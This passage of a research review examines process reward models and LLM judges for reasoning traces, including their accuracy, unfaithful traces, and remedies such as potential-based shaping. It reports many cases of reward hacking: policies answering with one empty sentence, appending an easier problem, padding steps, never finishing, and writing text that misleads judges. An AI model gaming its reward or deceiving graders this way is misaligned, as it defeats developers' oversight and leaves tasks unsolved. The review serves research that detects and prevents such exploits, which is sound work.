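Judges did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs were less accurate overall, but their accuracy stayed about level as traces got longer, which He and colleagues attribute to their grading one section at a time. Longer traces may also come from harder problems, so length alone may not explain the judges' decline.

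The 2026 scores are only modestly higher, but the labels account for part of the difficulty. DeltaBench counts a section as faulty if annotators marked it wrong or not useful. A correct calculation that didn't help therefore counts as an error, and a judge that checks only for false statements will miss it. The scoring also ignores flags after the last annotated section. When Wang and colleagues counted every flag, only 17% of GPT-5.4's flags matched the annotations.

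They also scored both DeltaBench and *Hard2Verify* by the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and sound steps, a measure on which random guessing scores 50. GPT-5.4 got 83.9 on *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions average about nine steps, and 61.8 on DeltaBench. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73.7 and 58.4. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks define errors differently, but the leading judges of early 2026 were much closer to guessing on DeltaBench's long traces than on *Hard2Verify*'s short proofs.

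### Several readings of the same trace

Wang and colleagues had several judge models read a reasoning trace independently and then discuss their findings. A moderator that sees only the discussion decides which judge speaks next and writes the verdict. With three copies of gpt-oss-120B, this method reached a balanced score of 61.5 on DeltaBench, compared with 55.7 for the best single copy.

The discussion added nothing to that score. Combining every flag from the three readings without discussion gave 61.7, while a majority vote gave 54.0. Each reading misses many errors, and different readings miss different ones, so requiring two of the three to agree loses most of the benefit of having several readings.

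The errors that judges find in a trace are still a poor guide to whether its final answer is right. A jury of four open models read 1,920 of nemotron-3-super's AIME traces. It found at least one error in 372 of the 384 traces that ended in a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 that ended in a right answer. Discarding every flagged trace would therefore lose about a third of the right answers.

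The flags were more useful as feedback. When nemotron-3-super tried the flagged problems again with the jury's explanations, it corrected 181 of the 372 wrong answers. With only the locations of the errors, it corrected 146. The experiment didn't include a second attempt without feedback, so it is unclear how many of these answers the model would have corrected anyway.

### Verifiers trained on long traces

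Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply their two rules to label 1.7 million training examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on those examples. On the steps of 800 solutions that included self-corrections, its F1 for recognising correct steps was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The difference matters more than it seems, because the published precision and recall figures imply that a grader passing every step could score up to 0.76.

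When the new PRM chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, its choice was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best older PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, both scored 26.7%.

Yang and colleagues found that labels from sampled completions also become less consistent as solutions get longer. They had two models complete the same partial solutions, and the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Labelling about a million steps this way took 23,000 hours of GPU time.

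In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose good traces for training smaller models. They had older PRMs each pick 1,000 traces out of 59,000, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. The model trained on the picks of *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM reached 67.8% accuracy on the MATH subset, slightly below the 68.4% from a random selection. Training on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's picks gave 77.0%, or 77.8% when that PRM read only the tidy final response and not the thinking before it.

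Their own PRM learns a step score with three parts:

- **Alignment:** how similar the step is to the corresponding step of the final response.
- **Quality:** GPT-4o's rating of the step's logic.
- **Coherence:** how well the step follows from the previous one, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

A second score covers the whole trace. GPT-4o extracts the trace's general strategy, another model uses that strategy to attempt the problem several times, and the score is the share of attempts that are correct. Traces chosen by this PRM raised accuracy to 84.8%, compared with 78.8% for 1,000 traces chosen by people.

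That is good evidence that the PRM selects useful training data, but not that it finds errors. The combined score gives the most weight to whichever of its three parts is highest. If a step scores 0.8 for alignment, 0.2 for quality and 0.5 for coherence, the combined score is 0.56, above the plain average of 0.50. A faulty step can therefore score fairly well if it resembles the final response. Zou and colleagues' step score also takes the final response as an input, so a developer couldn't use it unchanged on a trace that is still being written.

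### Does seeing the reasoning help a judge?

A judge that only has to decide whether an answer is right could ignore the reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only the answer with judges that also saw the reasoning. The table shows results for 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23% of them were right.

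| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. The prompt may have contributed to the rejections of right answers. Its instructions were to answer "certain" only if sure and "uncertain" otherwise, so a trace full of hesitation could lead a judge to reject an answer it had assessed as probably right.

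The strong judges lost most of their advantage when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% and 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong.

To find out what sways judges, researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the sentences came at the start, but only to 39% when they came at the end. Qwen3-8B's own acceptance rate as a judge fell from 91% to 61% and 86%, respectively. Making the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but more false sentences did not always lead to more rejections.

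Judges therefore respond to a trace's fluency as well as its content, and they give extra weight to the beginning. This is a problem for self-correcting traces, which often begin with a false start. However, these judges had to give their verdicts immediately, and a judge that can reason first may be less easily influenced.

### When does the answer form?

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied how an answer develops as a trace gets longer. They used five open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The method has three steps:

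1. Let the model write a full trace.
2. Cut the trace after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its tokens.
3. Give each piece back to the model, force it to answer at once and record the probability of each option.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy was 31% to 42% without any reasoning, depending on the model, and 49% to 73% with the full reasoning trace. Accuracy rose fastest after the 60% mark of the trace. In 7% to 11% of cases, the model answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after it.

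The content of the trace accounts for most of the improvement. A full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points across the two sets of questions. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by at most about 4 points, and a trace from another question raised it by at most 3. The original trace with its tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points.

A wrong answer partway through a reasoning trace is weak grounds for stopping early. Ballon and colleagues took traces that gave a wrong answer when cut off partway and had another, usually stronger, model continue them. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer 43% to 68% of the time when it continued from the 20% mark, and 25% to 50% of the time from the 80% mark. When it had to answer immediately at the 20% mark, it was right only 21% to 34% of the time. A forced answer shows what a model would choose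 if it stopped now, but it can be a poor guide to whether the model would succeed if it continued.

Without an answer key, the method also can't show whether an answer is correct. Models' confidence rose about equally for right and wrong answers as traces got longer, so a developer who waits until the model has settled on an answer can predict the final answer but won't know whether to trust it. In practice, nobody can tell that a trace is 20% complete until it has ended.

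The pattern of corrections may give some warning of a wrong answer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, analysed 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Isolated repairs early in a trace were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. A stopping rule based on these clusters did better at early and intermediate points than one based on length.

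The length of a reasoning trace is an unreliable signal of whether its answer is correct, because accuracy drops much more on long traces for some models than for others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH problems fell from a peak of 93% to 44% for the longest tenth of its traces. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth was still 84% accurate, a few points below its peak.

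### What if the trace doesn't explain the answer?

A grader can read only the reasoning a model writes down, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states instead of words. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. Models can therefore search and correct themselves without leaving any text to grade.

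A written trace can also disagree with the answer that follows it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B under pressure to change its answers. When the model first gave in, its trace still reached the right conclusion 50% to 55% of the time on three of the question sets, give or take 11 to 15 percentage points. Results on grade-school mathematics were different. Still, a grader that read only the trace would have approved many responses with wrong final answers.

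Ballon and colleagues' controls show that traces affect answers, since accuracy collapses when they replace a question's trace with one from another question. But a trace can affect an answer without fully describing how the model reached it, and they explicitly leave open whether the traces are full descriptions.

A written trace may not show how the model reached its answer, and how much this matters depends on what the grade is for. If someone wants to use the trace as a proof or as training data, its quality matters regardless of what happened inside the model. If the grade is used to forecast the final answer, a developer can measure how often it disagrees with finished answers. But a high grade is weak evidence that the model reached its answer for the reasons it wrote down, because a grader can't find faults in reasoning that never appears in the text.

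## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on step scores?

A language model trained on step scores can learn to raise its scores without solving more problems, which researchers call reward hacking. In an extreme case from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), a small language model learned to get the highest possible reward from a leading process reward model (PRM) but no longer solved any of the problems.

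Training exposes a grader's faults much more than testing does. When a grader picks the best of eight solutions, it scores only what the model would have written anyway, so a fault that affects one solution in 1,000 rarely matters. In training, each solution the grader overrates makes the model more likely to write similar ones, so the fault comes up more often.

Developers often try to limit this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the highest penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to

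starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a fault in the grader and gets a reward of 1, while all others get 0. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the exploit becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely relative to the other outputs and makes up 96% of the best-scoring policy's output. Training usually stops well before this point, but the penalty can also be much weaker. Rahman and colleagues used a β of 0.001 when they trained a policy with *ScalePRM*.

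The grader also becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reward hacking gets worse as the policy's outputs drift from the reward model's training data.

Training on step scores can improve a model at first and then make it worse. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training an agent, a model that carries out a task over many actions, with a PRM that had learned from 10,000 rollouts. The agent's success rate reached 82%, but it began to fall after 400 training steps and eventually dropped to 70%. The PRM's score rose throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

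### Elaborate mistakes and empty answers

Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions from *ProcessBench* and measured how the edits changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork's. Rewording, padding or shortening a solution rarely changed either PRM's score by more than 0.1, as one would hope.

The PRMs were less consistent when an edit should have lowered the score. In one test, the researchers paired each solution with an unrelated question, so a calculation of how far a man walks to work might appear under a question about the length of a rope. Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. Qwen's scores did fall sharply when only the numbers in the question changed, so they depend at least partly on the question. When the researchers inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, Qwen's score fell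 by about 1 for some solutions and barely moved for many others. Skywork's penalties were generally weaker.

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. For the Skywork run, they used a smaller PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. This PRM estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so the reward in that run was the lowest step score.

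| | Trained on Skywork's PRM | Trained on Qwen's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | Peaked at 3% to 4% | Fell to 0% |
| Typical output | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One introductory sentence |

On 30 problems, an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one right answer.

With Qwen's PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader of correctness is arguably right to give it a high score. But that score should not have been the whole reward, because a policy can avoid mistakes by not attempting the problem. Skywork's PRM made a more serious error. It is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave high scores to solutions that nearly always failed.

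To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems barely improved.

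This result also shows that testing a grader on a fixed set of solutions can miss weaknesses. In the editing tests, style seemed to have almost no effect on the scores from Skywork's PRM, yet during training the language model learned a style that the PRM rewarded. The comparison is imperfect because the editing tests used the larger version of the PRM.

The experiment was close to a worst case. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost none of these problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward without hacking, and no outcome reward penalised its wrong answers. *Kevin* (2025), a study of models that write programs for graphics processors, found that hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because hacked outputs may then be the only ones that receive a reward.

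GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one exploit in a group of 16 solutions gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the exploit's advantage is about 3.9. If seven of the others had legitimately earned a 1, its advantage would be only 1. The *Kevin* team moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one for this reason, but still had to block some shortcuts with stricter checks. A stronger policy trained on Tiwari and colleagues' PRMs might therefore do better, but it could still exploit them.

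### How the reward formula invites an exploit

Rahman and colleagues trained a more capable policy, with 7 billion parameters, on a wider range of mathematics problems. Their PRM writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, and then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of turning these verdicts into a training signal, and three kinds of exploit appeared:

| Training signal | What the policy learned to do |
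|---|---|
| Final verdict, with no rules on format | Append a different problem that it could solve |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Write more steps |
| Final verdict, applied only to steps whose own verdicts agree with it | Write more steps |
| 80% final verdict, 20% step rewards divided by the number of steps | Put everything in one step |

**Appended solutions.** In one example, the policy got a problem about walking speeds wrong, then added a simple matrix multiplication and solved it correctly. The PRM gave the whole text a reward of 1. Like Qwen's PRM in the swapped-question test, it approved correct work on the wrong problem. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with format rules that gave a solution no reward unless it had exactly one marked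 answer, one boxed expression and nothing after the answer.

A policy can raise its reward by splitting the same work into more steps. With one mistake, 80% of the steps are correct in a five-step solution, compared with 95% in a 20-step one. Under the 60/40 formula, the reward rises from 0.32 to 0.38, although the final answer is still wrong.

GRPO can magnify this small gain. Suppose a group has eight wrong solutions, four with a reward of 0.32 and four with 0.38. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four solutions had been right and four wrong. On a problem the policy can't solve, training therefore pushes as hard towards longer solutions as it would normally push towards right answers.

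In Rahman and colleagues' example, the language model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training. Later it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, including nine for a conversion that had previously taken two.

Under the selective formula, a step in a failed solution counts against the policy only if the process reward model (PRM) marks that step as wrong. The PRM performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so a long failed solution could avoid most of its penalty. Rahman and colleagues added a penalty on steps to address this. The 60/40 formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

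The last formula gives each step +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong, where K is the number of steps in the solution. As in *DeepSeekMath*, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. Without normalisation, the rewards from the start of a fully correct solution would total 1 regardless of its length. But normalisation subtracts the average step reward at every step, so longer solutions lose more.

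For example, suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has ten, and the rewards in each solution total 1. The average reward over all 11 steps is 2/11, or 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above this average, while the ten steps are each 0.08 below it, which adds up to −0.82 at the start of the solution. Training would therefore discourage the ten-step solution even though it is correct. The policy in the experiment learned to put its whole solution inside one step marker, and the remedy was again a penalty on steps.

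With the format rules in place, a policy rewarded using the PRM's final verdict averaged 47.4% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. The final-verdict reward doesn't include the step verdicts directly, although the PRM writes them before its final verdict.

### Agents that never finish

In tasks with many actions, a model can score well at each step and still fail to deliver anything. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found this with agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of task: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions.

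Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn, in which the agent reasons and uses its tools. The outcome reward came from comparison with the real trailer, from a different judge, or from both, depending on the task. The two rewards combined as follows:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The judge's scores encouraged the agent to look at more images, reason for longer and check its work. These habits probably helped at first, but later the agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or other resources.

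The formula does little to prevent this. It compares each turn's process score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number, which excludes attempts that have already finished. The process part therefore never penalises an agent just for continuing.

Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowering it to zero by update 30 and then using only the outcome reward:

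| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Fixed process weight | Faded process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Attempts cut off unfinished | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

Fading the weight on the process reward removed most of the damage, though the agent still failed to finish more often than it did with the outcome reward alone. Nearly all of the improvement over outcome-only training came from the longest task, sound and transitions. The average score on the other three tasks was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with the outcome reward alone.

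Step scores may have helped more on the longest task because its attempts mixed good and bad turns more evenly, and an outcome reward treats all turns in an attempt alike. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on that task as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% good and 9% bad on the task of selecting shots.

The timing of the fade may not transfer to other projects. Zhao and colleagues chose it after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a developer with a different task would have to find that point again.

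### Were DeepSeek's objections right?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) influenced many later reasoning models, and its developers decided against process reward models. For reasoning tasks, they avoided all learned reward models, whether these graded steps or outcomes, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. They instead trained the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

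*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the objections to process reward models: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained, which complicates training.

The objection that steps are hard to define has held up well for written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited this weakness by both splitting and merging steps. Defining steps is less of a problem for agents, because each turn has a natural beginning and end.

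Automated graders have become better at judging steps, but they are still unreliable. GPT-5 was far better than older process reward models at locating the first error in *Hard2Verify*'s Olympiad solutions, but it was still wrong too often to be an ideal training signal.

The word "inevitably" now seems too strong. Rahman and colleagues prevented the exploits they found, and Zhao and colleagues got a better agent by using process rewards for only part of the training. However, Zhao and colleagues' run had 50 updates, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a reward that works in a short run may still fail in a much longer one.

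Retraining may take fewer resources than DeepSeek's objection suggests. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one. The process reward depended on whether the critique made the same main points as a human's. Only some of the data had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the process reward for the rest.

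Wang and colleagues found that this second model gradually lost accuracy as the judge's critiques changed, unless they updated it at every training step. The updates needed a supply of human critiques, which many projects don't have. The whole method also made each training step 26% slower than outcome-only training for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one.

They also gave no process reward when the judge picked the wrong response. Without this rule, critique quality stopped improving late in training and sometimes fell. Under the rule, a good process score can't make up for a wrong outcome, as it could under the 60/40 formula in *ScalePRM*.

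### Graders of finished answers

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on a known right answer. But essays, advice and much other text have no such answer, so a learned grader has to score the finished text, and the model being trained can exploit that grader too. DeepSeek's developers limited reward models for helpfulness to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because they found that more steps with them could lead to hacking.

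In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a controlled experiment. They treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

When the judge gave its score immediately, every policy trained with it ended in severe reward hacking. The smaller judge's scores approached the maximum while the strong model's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and let the strong model's scores peak higher first, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

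A policy trained on scores from judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write text that misled judges instead of answering the request. The strong model also gave high scores to policies trained this way, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the outputs. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a separate benchmark, where it ranked above several leading models of 2025 in creative writing.

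Ordinary tests of the judges didn't predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the strong model, a 14-billion-parameter judge that received written scoring criteria but didn't reason scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 89.3. Yet the strong model's ratings fell for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge and rose for policies trained with the reasoning judge, in at least one case because the policy deceived the strong model.

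Even agreement among a model's own answers can fail as a reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its 16 attempts, and after 150 training steps it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

One remedy is to look for exploits while training continues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the policy's outputs periodically and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results on external tests. Without them, the habits spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't grade.

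### What is peculiar to step scores?

Even if the grader never makes a mistake, a model trained on step scores can change its reward by choosing how many steps to write and where each one ends. It can split one true statement into three, or state the obvious, and a perfect grader of correctness would have to approve every step. A reliable check of the final answer doesn't give the model this opportunity.

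Step scores can also reward work that never leads to an answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy trained on the sum of the current and later step scores. The PRM gave high scores to steps spent thinking about the problem, so training made those steps more common and incorrect attempts at a solution less common. Eventually the policy only thought about problems and never solved them. Replacing the sum with the lowest of the current and later scores removed the reward for adding steps. In the paper's example, it also lowered the probability of the first wrong step the most.

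*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which policies repeat early steps that have already earned partial credit. In its example, the correct answer is 117. A solution that reaches 117 gets the full reward of 1 regardless of its steps, and one that reaches 118, a known near miss, gets 0.6. All other solutions get a process score, minus 0.3 if they repeat steps. The repetition penalty would work for any kind of reasoning, but the other two rules require knowing the answer in advance, so they can't prevent the problem in proofs or essays.

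## Which ways of using step scores in language-model training hold up?

Step scores work best in training when extra steps can't raise the total reward and the reward still includes a reliable check of the final answer. Methods that meet both conditions usually do somewhat better than training on the final answer alone.

Adding up the scores fails the first condition. Suppose a PRM scores the bare problem 0.5. One solution has ten steps that each score 0.8, and another reaches the same answer in five steps that each score 0.9:

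| Total reward | Ten steps at 0.8 | Five steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the changes in score | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the changes, with the final score set to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding up the step scores favours the longer, weaker solution. Using the lowest score or the changes in score favours the better one. The last rule treats the two solutions alike, which is useful.

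*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that summing step scores can harm training. Rewarding Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for right answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the reward also included the summed step scores from a process reward model (PRM), accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The language model had learned to write extra steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these steps low but positive scores, such as 0.13, so each one still increased the total. A right answer added 5 to the reward, and 39 steps scored at 0.13 added slightly more.

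Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, called Clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step cannot raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, leaving out the PRM's score for the last step. The rewards from any earlier step onwards therefore add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow.

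With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point above training on right answers alone, so the repairs removed the harm but added little for this model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both among the remedies for repetition and padding.

### Why changes in score are safer

Let Φₜ be the grader's score for the prefix after step t, and Φ₀ its score for the problem alone. If each step's reward is the change it makes, the total over T steps is

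(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, which is called telescoping. If Φ_T is zero for every finished solution, regardless of the grader's score, the total becomes −Φ₀, which depends only on the problem.

For example, suppose a problem starts with a score of 0.5, a solution's prefixes score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and the score is set to 0 when the solution ends. The changes are +0.4, −0.6, +0.3 and −0.6, which add up to −0.5. A shorter solution with a single prefix score of 0.2 has changes of −0.3 and −0.2, which also add up to −0.5. Even if the grader was wrong about every prefix, only the outcome reward can make one solution's total reward higher than the other's.

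*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that the best policy stays the same if the reward added at each step is the change in a score assigned to each state, called a potential. It also proves that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. The paper traces some well-known failures in reinforcement learning to added rewards that do not have this form.

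If the grader can't change which policy is best, it can still change how quickly training finds it. From step t onwards, the remaining changes add up to −Φₜ₋₁, so the step gets credit for

final reward − Φₜ₋₁

With a good grader, a solution that fails from a prefix with a 90% chance of success gets −0.9, and one that fails from a prefix with a 10% chance gets only −0.1. This puts most of the blame where the solution went wrong. A bad grader adds noise instead. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, adding these rewards has the same effect as starting with different estimates.

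Delta doesn't have the same guarantee, because it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's. The total therefore includes the first step's score, so the policy can increase its reward by writing a first step that the PRM scores highly. With Gao and colleagues' weights, this bonus is at most a fifth of the reward for a right answer.

In practice, the guarantee is easy to lose. The most tempting mistake is to count the grader's final score in the reward. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, changes in score have a weight of 2, and the grader gives a wrong solution a final score of 0.95 and a right one 0.4. If we ignore the starting score, which is the same for both, the wrong solution gets 1.9 (2 × 0.95) and the right one gets 1.8 (1 + 2 × 0.4).

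Rewarding only the rises in score also breaks the guarantee, because a policy could repeatedly make a mistake that lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.2, correct it and earn 0.3 each time. Normalising each step's reward separately, as *DeepSeekMath* does, also stops the scores from cancelling. Solutions that hit the length limit need a final score of zero, or a policy can keep a high score by never finishing.

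### Crediting the worst step

*Stop Summation* stopped its policy from endlessly thinking about problems by replacing the sum of the step scores with the lowest one. Its method, PURE, assigns the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps. In practice, it multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1) and adds up the results. For scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, this gives 0.305, close to the minimum.

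The PRM had learned from PRM800K's human labels. *Stop Summation* used it to train three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with three kinds of reward. One run used only step scores and another only the known answers. A mixed run used step scores on every problem and known answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| | Untrained | Known answers only | Step scores only | Mixed |
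|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Summing the same step scores made training collapse at step 25. When training used the minimum step score instead, step scores alone worked about as well as known answers, and combining the two worked best for all three models.

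The 5-point average gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks. It comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. That is a difference of nine problems, and without them the average gain would be about half a point. The results also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, which tends to make unstable runs look better than they are.

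A PRM isn't safe to use alone even when training uses the minimum step score. A policy can still get a high minimum by writing very little, as it did in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. PURE's runs on step scores alone eventually failed in the same way, one starting at training step 270. In the mixed run, known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this failure, which may be PURE's most useful result for a developer with few reliable answers.

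### Progress as another model would see it

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also reward changes, but they measure them with a separate model, which they call the prover. A step's progress is the prover's chance of finishing correctly after the step, minus its chance before it. The credit for a step is

policy's chance of success after the step + α × prover's progress

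where α is a weight. The first term is what ordinary outcome training already estimates.

If the policy is its own prover, the second term adds nothing on average, because outcome training already favours steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. A prover that is too strong doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost any prefix. A useful step and a restatement of the question then both get a progress score of about zero. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, so its progress scores are also about zero.

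A prover of moderate strength can magnify differences that the policy barely shows. One way to build one is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them works. If its chance in one attempt is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Here is the progress for two steps, one on a hard problem and one on an easier problem:

| Policy's chance of success | Policy's own progress | Progress with 4 attempts | Progress with 32 attempts |
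|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Four attempts triple the signal on the hard problem and still leave some on the easier one.

The guarantee for changes in score doesn't apply to this formula. It credits a step for its own progress without accounting for later steps that may undo that progress, so the policy could learn steps that help the prover more than itself. Setlur and colleagues accept this risk to make the policy try steps it would otherwise rarely take. They prove that a prover helps more when it clearly distinguishes between the policy's possible steps, as long as its ranking of those steps doesn't differ too much from the policy's.

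Adding step scores from a grader trained to predict a prover's progress improved the training of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model matched outcome-only training in about a sixth as many iterations. That count excludes the rollouts used to train the grader, so the reduction in computation was smaller.

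The 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning was the best prover for both policies. Weaker provers can therefore help stronger policies, which would be hard to explain if the policy were only imitating the prover.

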